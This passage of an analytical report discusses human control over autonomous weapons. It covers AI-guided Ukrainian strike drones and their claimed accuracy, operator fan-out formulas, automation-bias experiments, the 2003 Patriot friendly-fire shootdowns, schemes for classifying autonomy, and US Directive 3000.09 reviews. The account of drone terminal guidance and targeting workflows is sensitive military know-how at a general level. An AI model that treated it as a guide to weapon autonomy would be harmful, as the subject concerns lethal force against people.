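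Similar systems have spread to other types of drone. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes an interceptor whose pilot confirms a target from up to 2 kilometres away and presses "Intercept", after which the drone flies to the target on its own. The pilot can still adjust the thrust or detonate the drone. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian summary of an interview with a former Ukrainian drone operator, reports that the Hornet's steep dives sometimes break this connection, so it needs to finish an attack on its own even without jamming.

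CSIS reports that in early 2025, pilots still flew most of the long-range Lyutyi drone's final approach by hand. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for that stage, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites Russian developers who say that their Tyuvik drone can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

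Ukraine holds that a human must make any decision to strike. In most of these systems a person chooses the target, but the software may influence exactly what that target is. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marks a point some distance from a car, it adjusts to the car. This helps when that is the car he meant, but if two cars are near the mark, the software may determine which one the drone hits.

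### How common and how accurate is it?

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones, or about one in 200. By November 2025, it had introduced dozens of targeting systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on medium-range ones.

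Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, claim that AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold this year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Both promote the technology, and the growth rate doesn't show what share of all strikes are AI-guided. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's figure of over 95%, quoted in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, covers drones of every kind, including those that a pilot flies all the way to the target, so it doesn't show that share either.

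The best-known claim about accuracy is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS reports that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single company's advertising but weaker than a count of strikes, and the companies sell the systems. The upper figure was also circulating as a forecast before the technology was widespread. In November 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported an official's prediction that AI-operated drones could hit about 80% of the time.

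Jajcay served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025 and kept his own statistics on drones without AI guidance. They hit the intended target and exploded in 43% of sorties, and enemy jamming brought down 31%. If guidance software had enabled every jammed drone to hit its target, the team's success rate would have been about 74%.

So a success rate of 70–80% is plausible, but it is near the best case, at least if jamming is the main problem the software fixes, because some drones will lose the signal before the pilot has found a target to lock onto. Jajcay's figures also suggest a smaller improvement. A rise from 43% to 74% is less than a doubling, while the interviewees claim that success becomes three to four times as likely. Part of the difference may be that they count different missions. Jajcay's success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if he includes missions his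 team had to decline, for example because of weather or known jamming. His figures come from one team in one sector, so they can't settle the matter.

Pilots' accounts are mixed. Mex said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the guidance. A pilot in another brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. More recent official trials have required drones to detect and lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, which suggests the ministry takes this weakness seriously.

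All these rates measure how often drones reached their targets, but none measures how often a drone hit the wrong vehicle after losing its signal, which matters more for judging whether the practice is safe.

### Does speed make autonomy unavoidable?

The argument from speed is that weapons are getting faster and more numerous, while human decisions are not getting faster. On this view, a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't, so every serious military will eventually have to let machines decide.

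The argument that a human cannot decide in time is largely right for the last seconds of a missile attack, since no training will make a person reliable in 1.6 seconds. But it applies to far fewer cases than its supporters need. A person has plenty of time to decide whether to fire on the walking intruder, a bridge or a parked aircraft. Even the Ukrainian drones mostly lose contact with their operators because of jamming, and a pilot with a clear picture usually has time to choose a target.

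Better links can solve that part of the problem. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones unroll a fibre-optic cable that jammers can't affect, so the pilot can stay in control until impact. The cable can snag, and it prevents the drone from circling. Jajcay reports that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that one radio-controlled sortie costs about $500. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. If these prices are typical, using software to finish the attack is a cheaper way to deal with jamming than using cable.

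Links can also give the crew more time against fast missiles by relaying warnings from further away. If an aircraft detects the 850-metre-per-second missile 60 kilometres from the ship and passes on the warning, the crew has about 70 seconds. That is again enough for the 33-second procedure with a human in the loop, at least for a single missile.

Another response is to authorise attacks in advance. The Strategist reports a Dutch argument that people can keep meaningful control in a "wider loop" by setting the criteria for targets, even if nobody confirms or aborts each attack. Critics object that this is "set and forget". The objection is stronger the longer the weapon operates, as with loitering munitions that fly for hours.

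Prior authorisation therefore needs limits on area, duration and type of target. Horowitz suggests that an autonomous weapon confined to a small area in a clear war zone may pose few problems, whereas drones that patrol in search of insurgents would be much riskier. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* similarly warns that an error by a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make it a threat to civilians or friendly troops. At 150 kilometres per hour, that flight lasts 80 minutes, compared with 36 seconds for the drone that locks on from 1 kilometre away. Designers have also limited targets. Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, but its land version, C-RAM, can engage only incoming projectiles, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to hurt bystanders.

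Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, develop prior authorisation for naval vehicles that may lose contact with their commanders. They write mission orders in a form that both people and software can read. Software can then check the orders for contradictions before the mission, and the vehicle has its limits on board. They conclude that this can preserve human control across long distances and periods. The work is based on scenarios and simulation, and was funded by Raytheon, which makes Phalanx.

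One scenario is a good argument against reacting as fast as possible. An enemy makes a hospital ship emit a warship's radio signals. A robot swarm that responds immediately attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. Under the researchers' rules, a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force, so the vehicles don't attack the hospital ship. If the link is down, the vehicles must hold fire, and a commander who writes this rule into the orders has to accept that some real warships will get away.

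## What one operator can supervise and judge well

An operator with a working link and plenty of time can still supervise badly. Armed forces want one person to run several vehicles, which divides that person's attention. The more reliably a vehicle operates on its own, the less reason its supervisor has to keep watching it.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise at once. The standard formula is:

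fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. If an uncrewed aircraft can search alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can help six other aircraft while the first one works alone. The fan-out, or the number of aircraft one operator can handle, is therefore 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7.

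In practice, a vehicle that needs help often has to wait for it, because the operator is busy with another vehicle or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft waits 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to 180 ÷ 60 + 1 = 4.

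Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, credit the standard formula to the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood. But Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper, *Fan-out*, uses a slightly different formula, which divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time includes any time the robot keeps making progress while the operator is dealing with it. If the robot in the example keeps moving during those 30 seconds, its activity time is 210 seconds and the fan-out is again 7. If it stands still, its activity time is 180 seconds and the fan-out is 6. Both results can describe the same team of seven robots, with one always standing still while the operator helps it.

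The waiting-time formula is also a simplification, because it adds all waiting time to the interaction time. That makes sense when an aircraft waits unnoticed, since the operator's time is wasted. But when an aircraft queues, the operator is helping another one, so counting the whole wait as lost probably makes the limit too low. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

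Both formulas use average times and don't account for several vehicles needing attention at once. The operator in the example would be busy every second with seven aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. This operator would be busy 57% of the time with four aircraft and 71% with five, just over that threshold.

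Interaction time and neglect time also depend on the operator and the size of the team, not only on the vehicle. Olsen and Wood divide an interaction into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the team grows. They also tried to measure neglect time by placing robots at random in a simulated world and timing how long each one ran before it got stuck. The figures were too high, because real users didn't trust the robots to solve small problems and stepped in early.

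Nehme and Cummings point out that neither formula measures how well the whole mission goes. For a weapon, the most serious omission is the quality of the decisions. An operator who approves every request after a two-second glance would have a fan-out of 180 ÷ 2 + 1 = 91, even if many of those approvals were wrong.

### Supervising four aircraft or 16 missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their ideas on 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or in officer training. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes. Participants changed the plans when threats or targets changed, approved or carried out the attacks, and answered questions from a simulated superior. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

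Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and another showed the same information as a coloured timeline. A more advanced timeline also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. The most automated display used management by exception, so the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

On average, the aircraft waited 82 seconds while operators worked out and sent a solution, 35 seconds in queues, and 264 seconds because an operator who was doing nothing else hadn't realised that anything was wrong. Cummings and Mitchell call this last problem a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next). Some operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling. Others let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away.

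When Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting times, the estimated fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The smallest drop was with management by exception. In the busy sessions, operators using the display that recommended changes had the worst lapses. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each display, so the results may partly reflect differences between those people, but they suggest that good advice about one problem can distract an operator from a worse one.

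The Tomahawk's data link created similar work for the US Navy. Cummings (2004) reports that answering instant messages interfered with a simulated task in which a controller watches missiles on a map and redirects them as the battle changes. In another simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles to urgent targets while handling secondary tasks. At 16 missiles, their situation awareness and three measures of performance were significantly worse.

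People could manage 12 missiles when others struggled with four aircraft because a missile mainly needs a destination, while each aircraft needed a route, an attack and a check on the damage. A fan-out figure therefore applies only to the task that produced it. Experience with real aircraft is another reason for caution. Cook and Smallman report that an attempt to let one crew control several Predators had limited success.

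People also lose track when they have too little to do, so giving the operator fewer vehicles does not solve everything. Long, dull watches weaken vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10–15% within the first half-hour. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions were too short and eventful to show much of this effect. A supervisor watching a reliable aircraft fly a ten-hour patrol would be much more exposed to it.

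### Following a machine's bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can make an operator miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or act on a wrong warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from a picture with some of its features hidden. They then received advice, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and described that adviser as well tested or still under test.

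Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their figures measure all reliance on the advice, including changes from wrong to right, so only part of that reliance was a mistake.

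A later experiment suggests that military personnel perform this task differently from the public, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

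In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' model gives rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference in switching remains after the model adjusts for this.

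Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates people's distrust. They analysed 516 cadet rounds, nearly as many as expected if they used every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, where keeping the answer isn't a rejection of the advice.

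Rejecting a system's correct advice can still be deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

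In the better-documented case, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* states that a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Both crew members died.

The Patriot's operators judged the target from an icon on a screen. The system's computers classify an object and display the result as an icon, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The operators followed the correct procedures, including sending an electronic query to which a friendly aircraft should respond by identifying itself. But the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, apparently without its crew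 knowing. The Patriot destroyed the aircraft three minutes after classifying it as a missile.

Several accounts say the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working without its normal connections to other units, not that it fired by itself. FlightGlobal reports that vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a summary of the US Central Command investigation, states that the crew fired, so the human was in the loop by Scharre and Horowitz's definition.

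The crew could have held fire, but if the icon had been correct, the missile might have killed them. With working communications, they could have asked whether anyone else was tracking a friendly aircraft. They could also have questioned the icon. The Cove asks how the system could have mistaken the Tornado for a missile given its speed, altitude and angle of descent, and that it was flying as one of a pair. But newly trained operators would have needed unusual confidence to trust such doubts over the system while a missile seemed to be approaching.

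Investigators in both countries did not blame a single person or fault. Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings to Parliament, named the misidentification as the immediate cause but said that several factors had contributed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists these factors, which include the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's autonomous operation and the aircraft's route. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world, although the battery faced only Iraq's.

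The other aircraft was a US Navy fighter flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which responded by bombing the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

A US Army briefing later in 2003 recommended operating the Patriot manually and avoiding autonomous batteries. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the Army's admission in the briefing that earlier exercises had shown the system positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. SpaceNews reports that the Board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, and that the system could not combine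 its own radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board also wrote that it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed such a familiar problem.

Manual operation alone might not have saved the Tornado, because a person made the decision to fire. The Patriot crew also needed a way to check the target independently of the system's own classification. The Board's finding about other sensors is therefore at least as important as its finding about autonomy.

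### When the operator only approves

The Tornado case supports a general objection to relying on a human in the loop. The machine determines which targets the operator considers and supplies most of what the operator knows about them. If the machine is usually right and hesitation is dangerous, a sensible operator will get into the habit of agreeing, and the approval step will add delay but very little judgement.

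More accurate machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

An operator's approval rate doesn't show how well they judge a system's proposals. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. An operator who rejects exactly those 20 approves 98% of the proposals, and so does one who rejects 20 at random and probably catches none of the errors. To tell the two apart, an armed force would have to include proposals it knows to be wrong in exercises and count how many each operator catches.

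Recent targeting software makes such tests more urgent. Kahn and colleagues report that the Maven Smart System, which the United States has used extensively in its war against Iran, gives commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. With Maven, 20 people in one American corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. If the 20 handled as many targets as the larger cell had, each person was responsible for about 100 times as many. That may be fine if Maven took over only the clerical work, but the higher load is dangerous if Maven also took over the checking.

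Early reports claimed that operators of Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. If so, the most important human decision was where to set that threshold, and an operator who carefully approved each target could still have been applying a bad standard.

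People who defend a human in the loop have several replies, of which training has the best experimental support. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI and its responsible use, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still under test, whereas the young, university-educated public made almost no distinction. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to receive training, so the difference may come from the kind of person who attends West Point. Timing may also matter, because the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI much more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could work, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military". A short introductory course might even do harm, since reliance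 on AI in the nine-country experiment was highest among people with moderate knowledge.

Interface design is another reply, but the four-aircraft experiment shows that it can help or hurt. Cook and Smallman's interviews found that existing displays did not meet the needs of even today's operators, but did not test a solution. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that favours designs that encourage people to check the machine's output independently, and warns that complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust. A simple way to encourage checking is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the machine's. Participants in both aircraft-identification experiments worked in that order, while the Patriot's operators saw the computer's conclusion first. The cadets' low error rate may therefore not apply to systems that work like the Patriot.

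More time to deliberate should also help, when the threat allows it. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both less time and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. The Tornado case suggests that time is not enough by itself. The Patriot's crew had three minutes, far longer than participants had in either experiment, but they had no independent source to consult.

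The last reply is to give operators real authority to refuse. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that requiring a human to authorise each attack creates a natural fail-safe, because the person can stop a malfunctioning weapon before it does more damage. He thinks effective control depends on whether operators can predict the system's behaviour and correct it in time, and he sets aside the legal debate about "meaningful" human control. This is a good argument for having a person who can refuse, but it isn't evidence that people will refuse when they should. Kahn and colleagues add that an army can undermine its operators if its procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. The rules in 2003 protected a crew that fired at a friendly aircraft by mistake, and operators who doubt the machine also need rules that protect them if they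 hold fire by mistake.

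## Why one system can belong to several classes

An operator who approves every attack a drone makes may do almost none of the flying. The autopilot corrects for gusts of wind many times a second, too fast for anyone to intervene, so the operator is out of the loop for keeping the aircraft steady. The operator watches the software search a road for vehicles and can redirect it, and so is on the loop for the search. The drone cannot fire until the operator consents, which puts the operator in the loop for the attack.

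The main objection to putting each military system into one of three classes is that autonomy belongs to particular functions, such as steering or choosing a target, and the same function can work differently in each phase of a mission. A drone might need permission to change course near an airport but not over the open sea. Scharre and Horowitz call it "meaningless" to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. They cite a NATO policy document that also recommends describing functions, rather than whole vehicles, as autonomous.

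Boeing (2025) describes a missile test in which people and machines divided the work. An MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, shot down a target drone. During the flight, an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took charge of the MQ-28. An F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target, and the three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", although by its own account the E-7A authorised the attack. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the MQ-28 destroyed the target while working with the E-7A, but only Boeing mentions the authorisation.

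### Where the loop begins and ends

The MQ-28 fired an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The training card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, produced with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, uses this missile to show how ambiguous the phrase is.

A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges that it is hostile and releases a missile, which then uses its own radar to find and intercept the aircraft. The human is in the loop for this shot if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but out of it if the term means the guidance after launch.

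The card lists six positions for the human, including "beside the loop" for someone who works with the software as a partner and "after the loop" for someone who only reviews the results. These extra labels don't remove the ambiguity, because a writer still has to say which loop each one refers to.

Whether a weapon has a human in the loop depends on which decisions the loop includes. If it includes the decision to use the weapon, every weapon has a human in the loop. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who illustrates this with what the British defence ministry calls the empty hangar problem. Nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an aircraft has decided by itself to go to war. People will always decide to use these weapons, so a promise to keep a human in that loop would not exclude any weapon. Even Harpy would qualify,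 because somebody launches it. If the loop includes only guidance, every homing missile since the Second World War has the human out of the loop.

For decisions about force, the most useful loop to consider is the one around the choice of target, and the US definitions are based on it. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the current text still counts homing weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous. This would include an AMRAAM that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft.

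Once the function is named, it still has to be defined. Roff asks whether "select" in the US definition means anything more than "detect". If two aircraft are in front of the AMRAAM when its radar switches on, the missile may detect both and pursue one. Whether the pilot selected that aircraft depends on whether the pilot intended to attack either of them, which can't be determined from the missile's design.

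### Two axes instead of three classes

The National Research Council proposed a more detailed description alongside its three classes. It uses two measurements:

- Mission complexity is the number of different things the people and machine can do together, such as launching, avoiding bad weather, searching for targets and flying in formation. It makes no difference whether a person or the machine does them.
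- Degree of autonomy is roughly the share of those things that the machine handles without direct human involvement at the time. It runs from 0% to 100%.

The Council multiplies the two to get what it calls mission autonomy, on a scale with a maximum of 10:

mission autonomy = mission complexity × degree of autonomy

The scores below are invented for illustration, with mission complexity on a scale from 1 to 10.

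| System | Mission complexity | Degree of autonomy | Mission autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Crewed fighter | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Armed drone | 6 | 50% | 3 |

The two axes clearly separate the thermostat from the fighter, but multiplying them gives both systems the same score. The Council's objection to describing autonomy with a single number therefore applies to its own combined score, and the two measurements are more informative when kept separate.

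Even the percentage can hide whether a person controls the firing, which matters most to people on the ground. If the drone has only three functions, its 50% could be an average of 100% for flying, 50% for searching and 0% for firing. A second drone could score 0% for flying, because a person steers it throughout, 50% for searching and 100% for firing, because it shoots without human approval. It would have the same average and the same mission autonomy of 3.

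The Council designed its axes for engineers, and they are better suited to that purpose. It wanted designers to choose a degree of autonomy deliberately, as they choose an aircraft's range or speed. It also found that vehicles with more mission autonomy generally belonged to more complex systems, partly because people expected autonomous vehicles to be less predictable and added more human oversight. Giving a machine more autonomy can therefore increase supervision, at least until people trust it.

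### The Army and NIST scales

The US Army used a ten-level scale of autonomy for its Future Combat System, a programme that included a large family of robots. At level 1, a person steers the vehicle by remote control. At level 3, the vehicle follows a preplanned path. At level 5, it avoids hazards on easy ground with significant help from an operator, and at level 8 it cooperates with other vehicles. At level 10, it carries out missions with no supervision.

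This scale combines driving skill, difficult terrain, teamwork and freedom from supervision, as if they always increased together. A robot that crosses an easy field unsupervised belongs at level 5 for its terrain and level 10 for its lack of supervision. The National Research Council made the same criticism of one-dimensional scales in general, arguing that they measure a diagonal line between autonomy and complexity. The Army's scale also leaves out who decides to fire, and its table is inconsistent about level 10, which has "operator oversight" in one column and no supervision in another.

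The Air Force came closer to describing separate functions. Its scale had different levels for observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents a scheme that a working group developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scheme has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Huang and colleagues use the example of a washing machine to explain why one axis is not enough. A washing machine runs a whole cycle without human help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous on that basis.

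The environmental axis accounts for the difficulty of the surroundings, which the Council's two axes do not. One proposed measure divides the number of choices a robot could make by the number that would work. The result is 1 in an open field where every direction is acceptable, 4 at a junction where only one of four roads leads to the destination, and infinite if nothing will work. Huang and colleagues add a separate rating for how difficult the correct choice is to carry out, because a bridge may be the right choice and still be barely wide enough to cross.

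One measure of a system's independence from humans is the share of mission time that an operator spends interacting with it. This is easy to calculate but can be misleading. An operator who spends five seconds of a ten-hour flight approving an attack is involved for only about 0.01% of the time but makes the most important decision of the flight. Other measures, such as whether the operator assigns whole missions, sets routes or controls individual movements, partly correct for this.

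Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their axes overlap and consider a single combined score probably too simple. An average can also hide a fatal weakness. A robot that scores 9 for tactics and 1 for perception averages 5, but its tactics are no use against a target it can't detect. They suggest using the lower score in such cases. They also exclude missiles from their definition of an unmanned system, so the framework could rate the MQ-28 but not the AMRAAM it fired.

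### The case for abandoning levels

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisory panel, recommended giving up levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, objects that levels focus attention on the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, several functions run at once, and people may control some while software controls others.

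The Board traces many of these scales to a misunderstanding. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, had created a list of levels in work for NASA to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. Later users treated the levels as stages of progress and planned development programmes to move systems up through them. Such a programme might spend its budget moving a robot from level 5 to level 6 when the operators' real problem is a confusing screen. The Board warns that these programmes produce brittle designs, which fail when conditions change and need extra staff to do what the system can't.

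It recommended examining each design from three viewpoints:

- *Who is using the system.* A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans for several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation. Designers decide for each job whether a person, a computer or both should do it.
- *When they are using it.* Software might plan the route and handle take-off, share the work with people during the main part of the mission, and then bring the vehicle home.
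- *What the design gives up.* The Board lists five trade-offs. They are the best result in expected conditions against the ability to adapt, following a plan efficiently against noticing that it no longer works, central against distributed control, a local view against the whole picture, and short-term against long-term goals.

This framework describes a drone's mission much better than a single level does. But the task force's job was to help the Pentagon use autonomy more widely, and its framework is little help in deciding which weapons to restrict. The Defense Science Board also claims that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level. Nobody could call back a 1991 Tomahawk, so this is true only if "supervise" includes setting limits before launch, and by that definition every weapon has a human in the loop.

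Roff's research shows that existing weapons can also be described function by function. According to Conn, she checked 284 weapon systems for about 20 capabilities, including navigation, homing, target identification and firing. She found that most "smart" weapons are good at moving and at identifying targets, but few if any can set their own goals. The data don't show whether a person has to approve each shot, because "firing" is a yes-or-no entry. They also cover manufacturers in only five countries, which leaves out Israel's Harpy.

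### Why coarse classes are still useful

Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* argues that although autonomy is a matter of degree, dividing it into Scharre and Horowitz's three categories allows military planners, lawmakers and human rights groups to treat the more threatening kinds differently. A legislature can debate whether a human must be in the loop for choosing targets, but it would struggle to debate 20 capabilities for each of 284 weapons, or the right balance among five design trade-offs.

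The Defense Science Board's objection is much weaker against classes that apply to one named function. Under Scharre and Horowitz's test, the drone at the start of this section clearly has a human in the loop for choosing targets, and its automatic steering doesn't change that.

Naming one function can draw attention away from another. Describing a human as in the loop for approving targets may be accurate but leave out the software that chose which candidates to show. The human role can also change during an operation, as when a ship's crew switches a gun to automatic mode because too many missiles are approaching. A useful classification therefore has to name both the function and the phase of the operation, and a complicated system will need several classifications.

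### How to classify a system

The following procedure combines the Council's distinctions with the loop categories.

1. Name the function, such as steering, searching or deciding to attack.
2. Name the phase of the mission.
3. Ask who makes the decision: people before launch (scripted), an operator over a link (supervised) or the software itself (closer to intelligent).
4. Ask whether the machine waits for approval (human in the loop) and, if it doesn't, whether somebody can stop it in time (on the loop) or nobody can (out of the loop).
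5. Ask what happens if the link fails, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for that situation.

The table applies these steps to the attack phase of the MQ-28 test. The classes are inferences from Boeing's account and the training card's description of the missile.

| Function | Who decides | Does the machine wait? | If the link fails | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving into position | Probably the aircraft's software | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
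| Deciding to attack | The E-7A operator | Apparently yes | Not stated | Supervised, with the human in the loop |
| Steering the missile | The missile, towards a target people chose | No | It continues with its own radar | Scripted, with the human out of the loop |

The most important gap is in the second row, which leaves out what the MQ-28 does when it loses contact with the E-7A. If it always holds fire, it cannot attack without a person's approval, but if its software may attack anyway, the human is in the loop only while the link works.

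## Rules that depend on the class of a system

When the US military orders a missile for pilots to fire at aircraft they have chosen, the ordinary rules for buying weapons apply. If the missile will search for aircraft and choose among them, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve the project before development, and three to approve it again before the weapon enters service. Governments at the UN have spent more than a decade discussing whether international law should draw a similar line.

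### Which weapons need senior review

The latest public version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes it as the first major update since 2012. The reviewers before development are the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. For the review before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research.

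The reviewers check that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. They also look for tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon. Before approving it for service, they need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

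Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only equipment as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against equipment.
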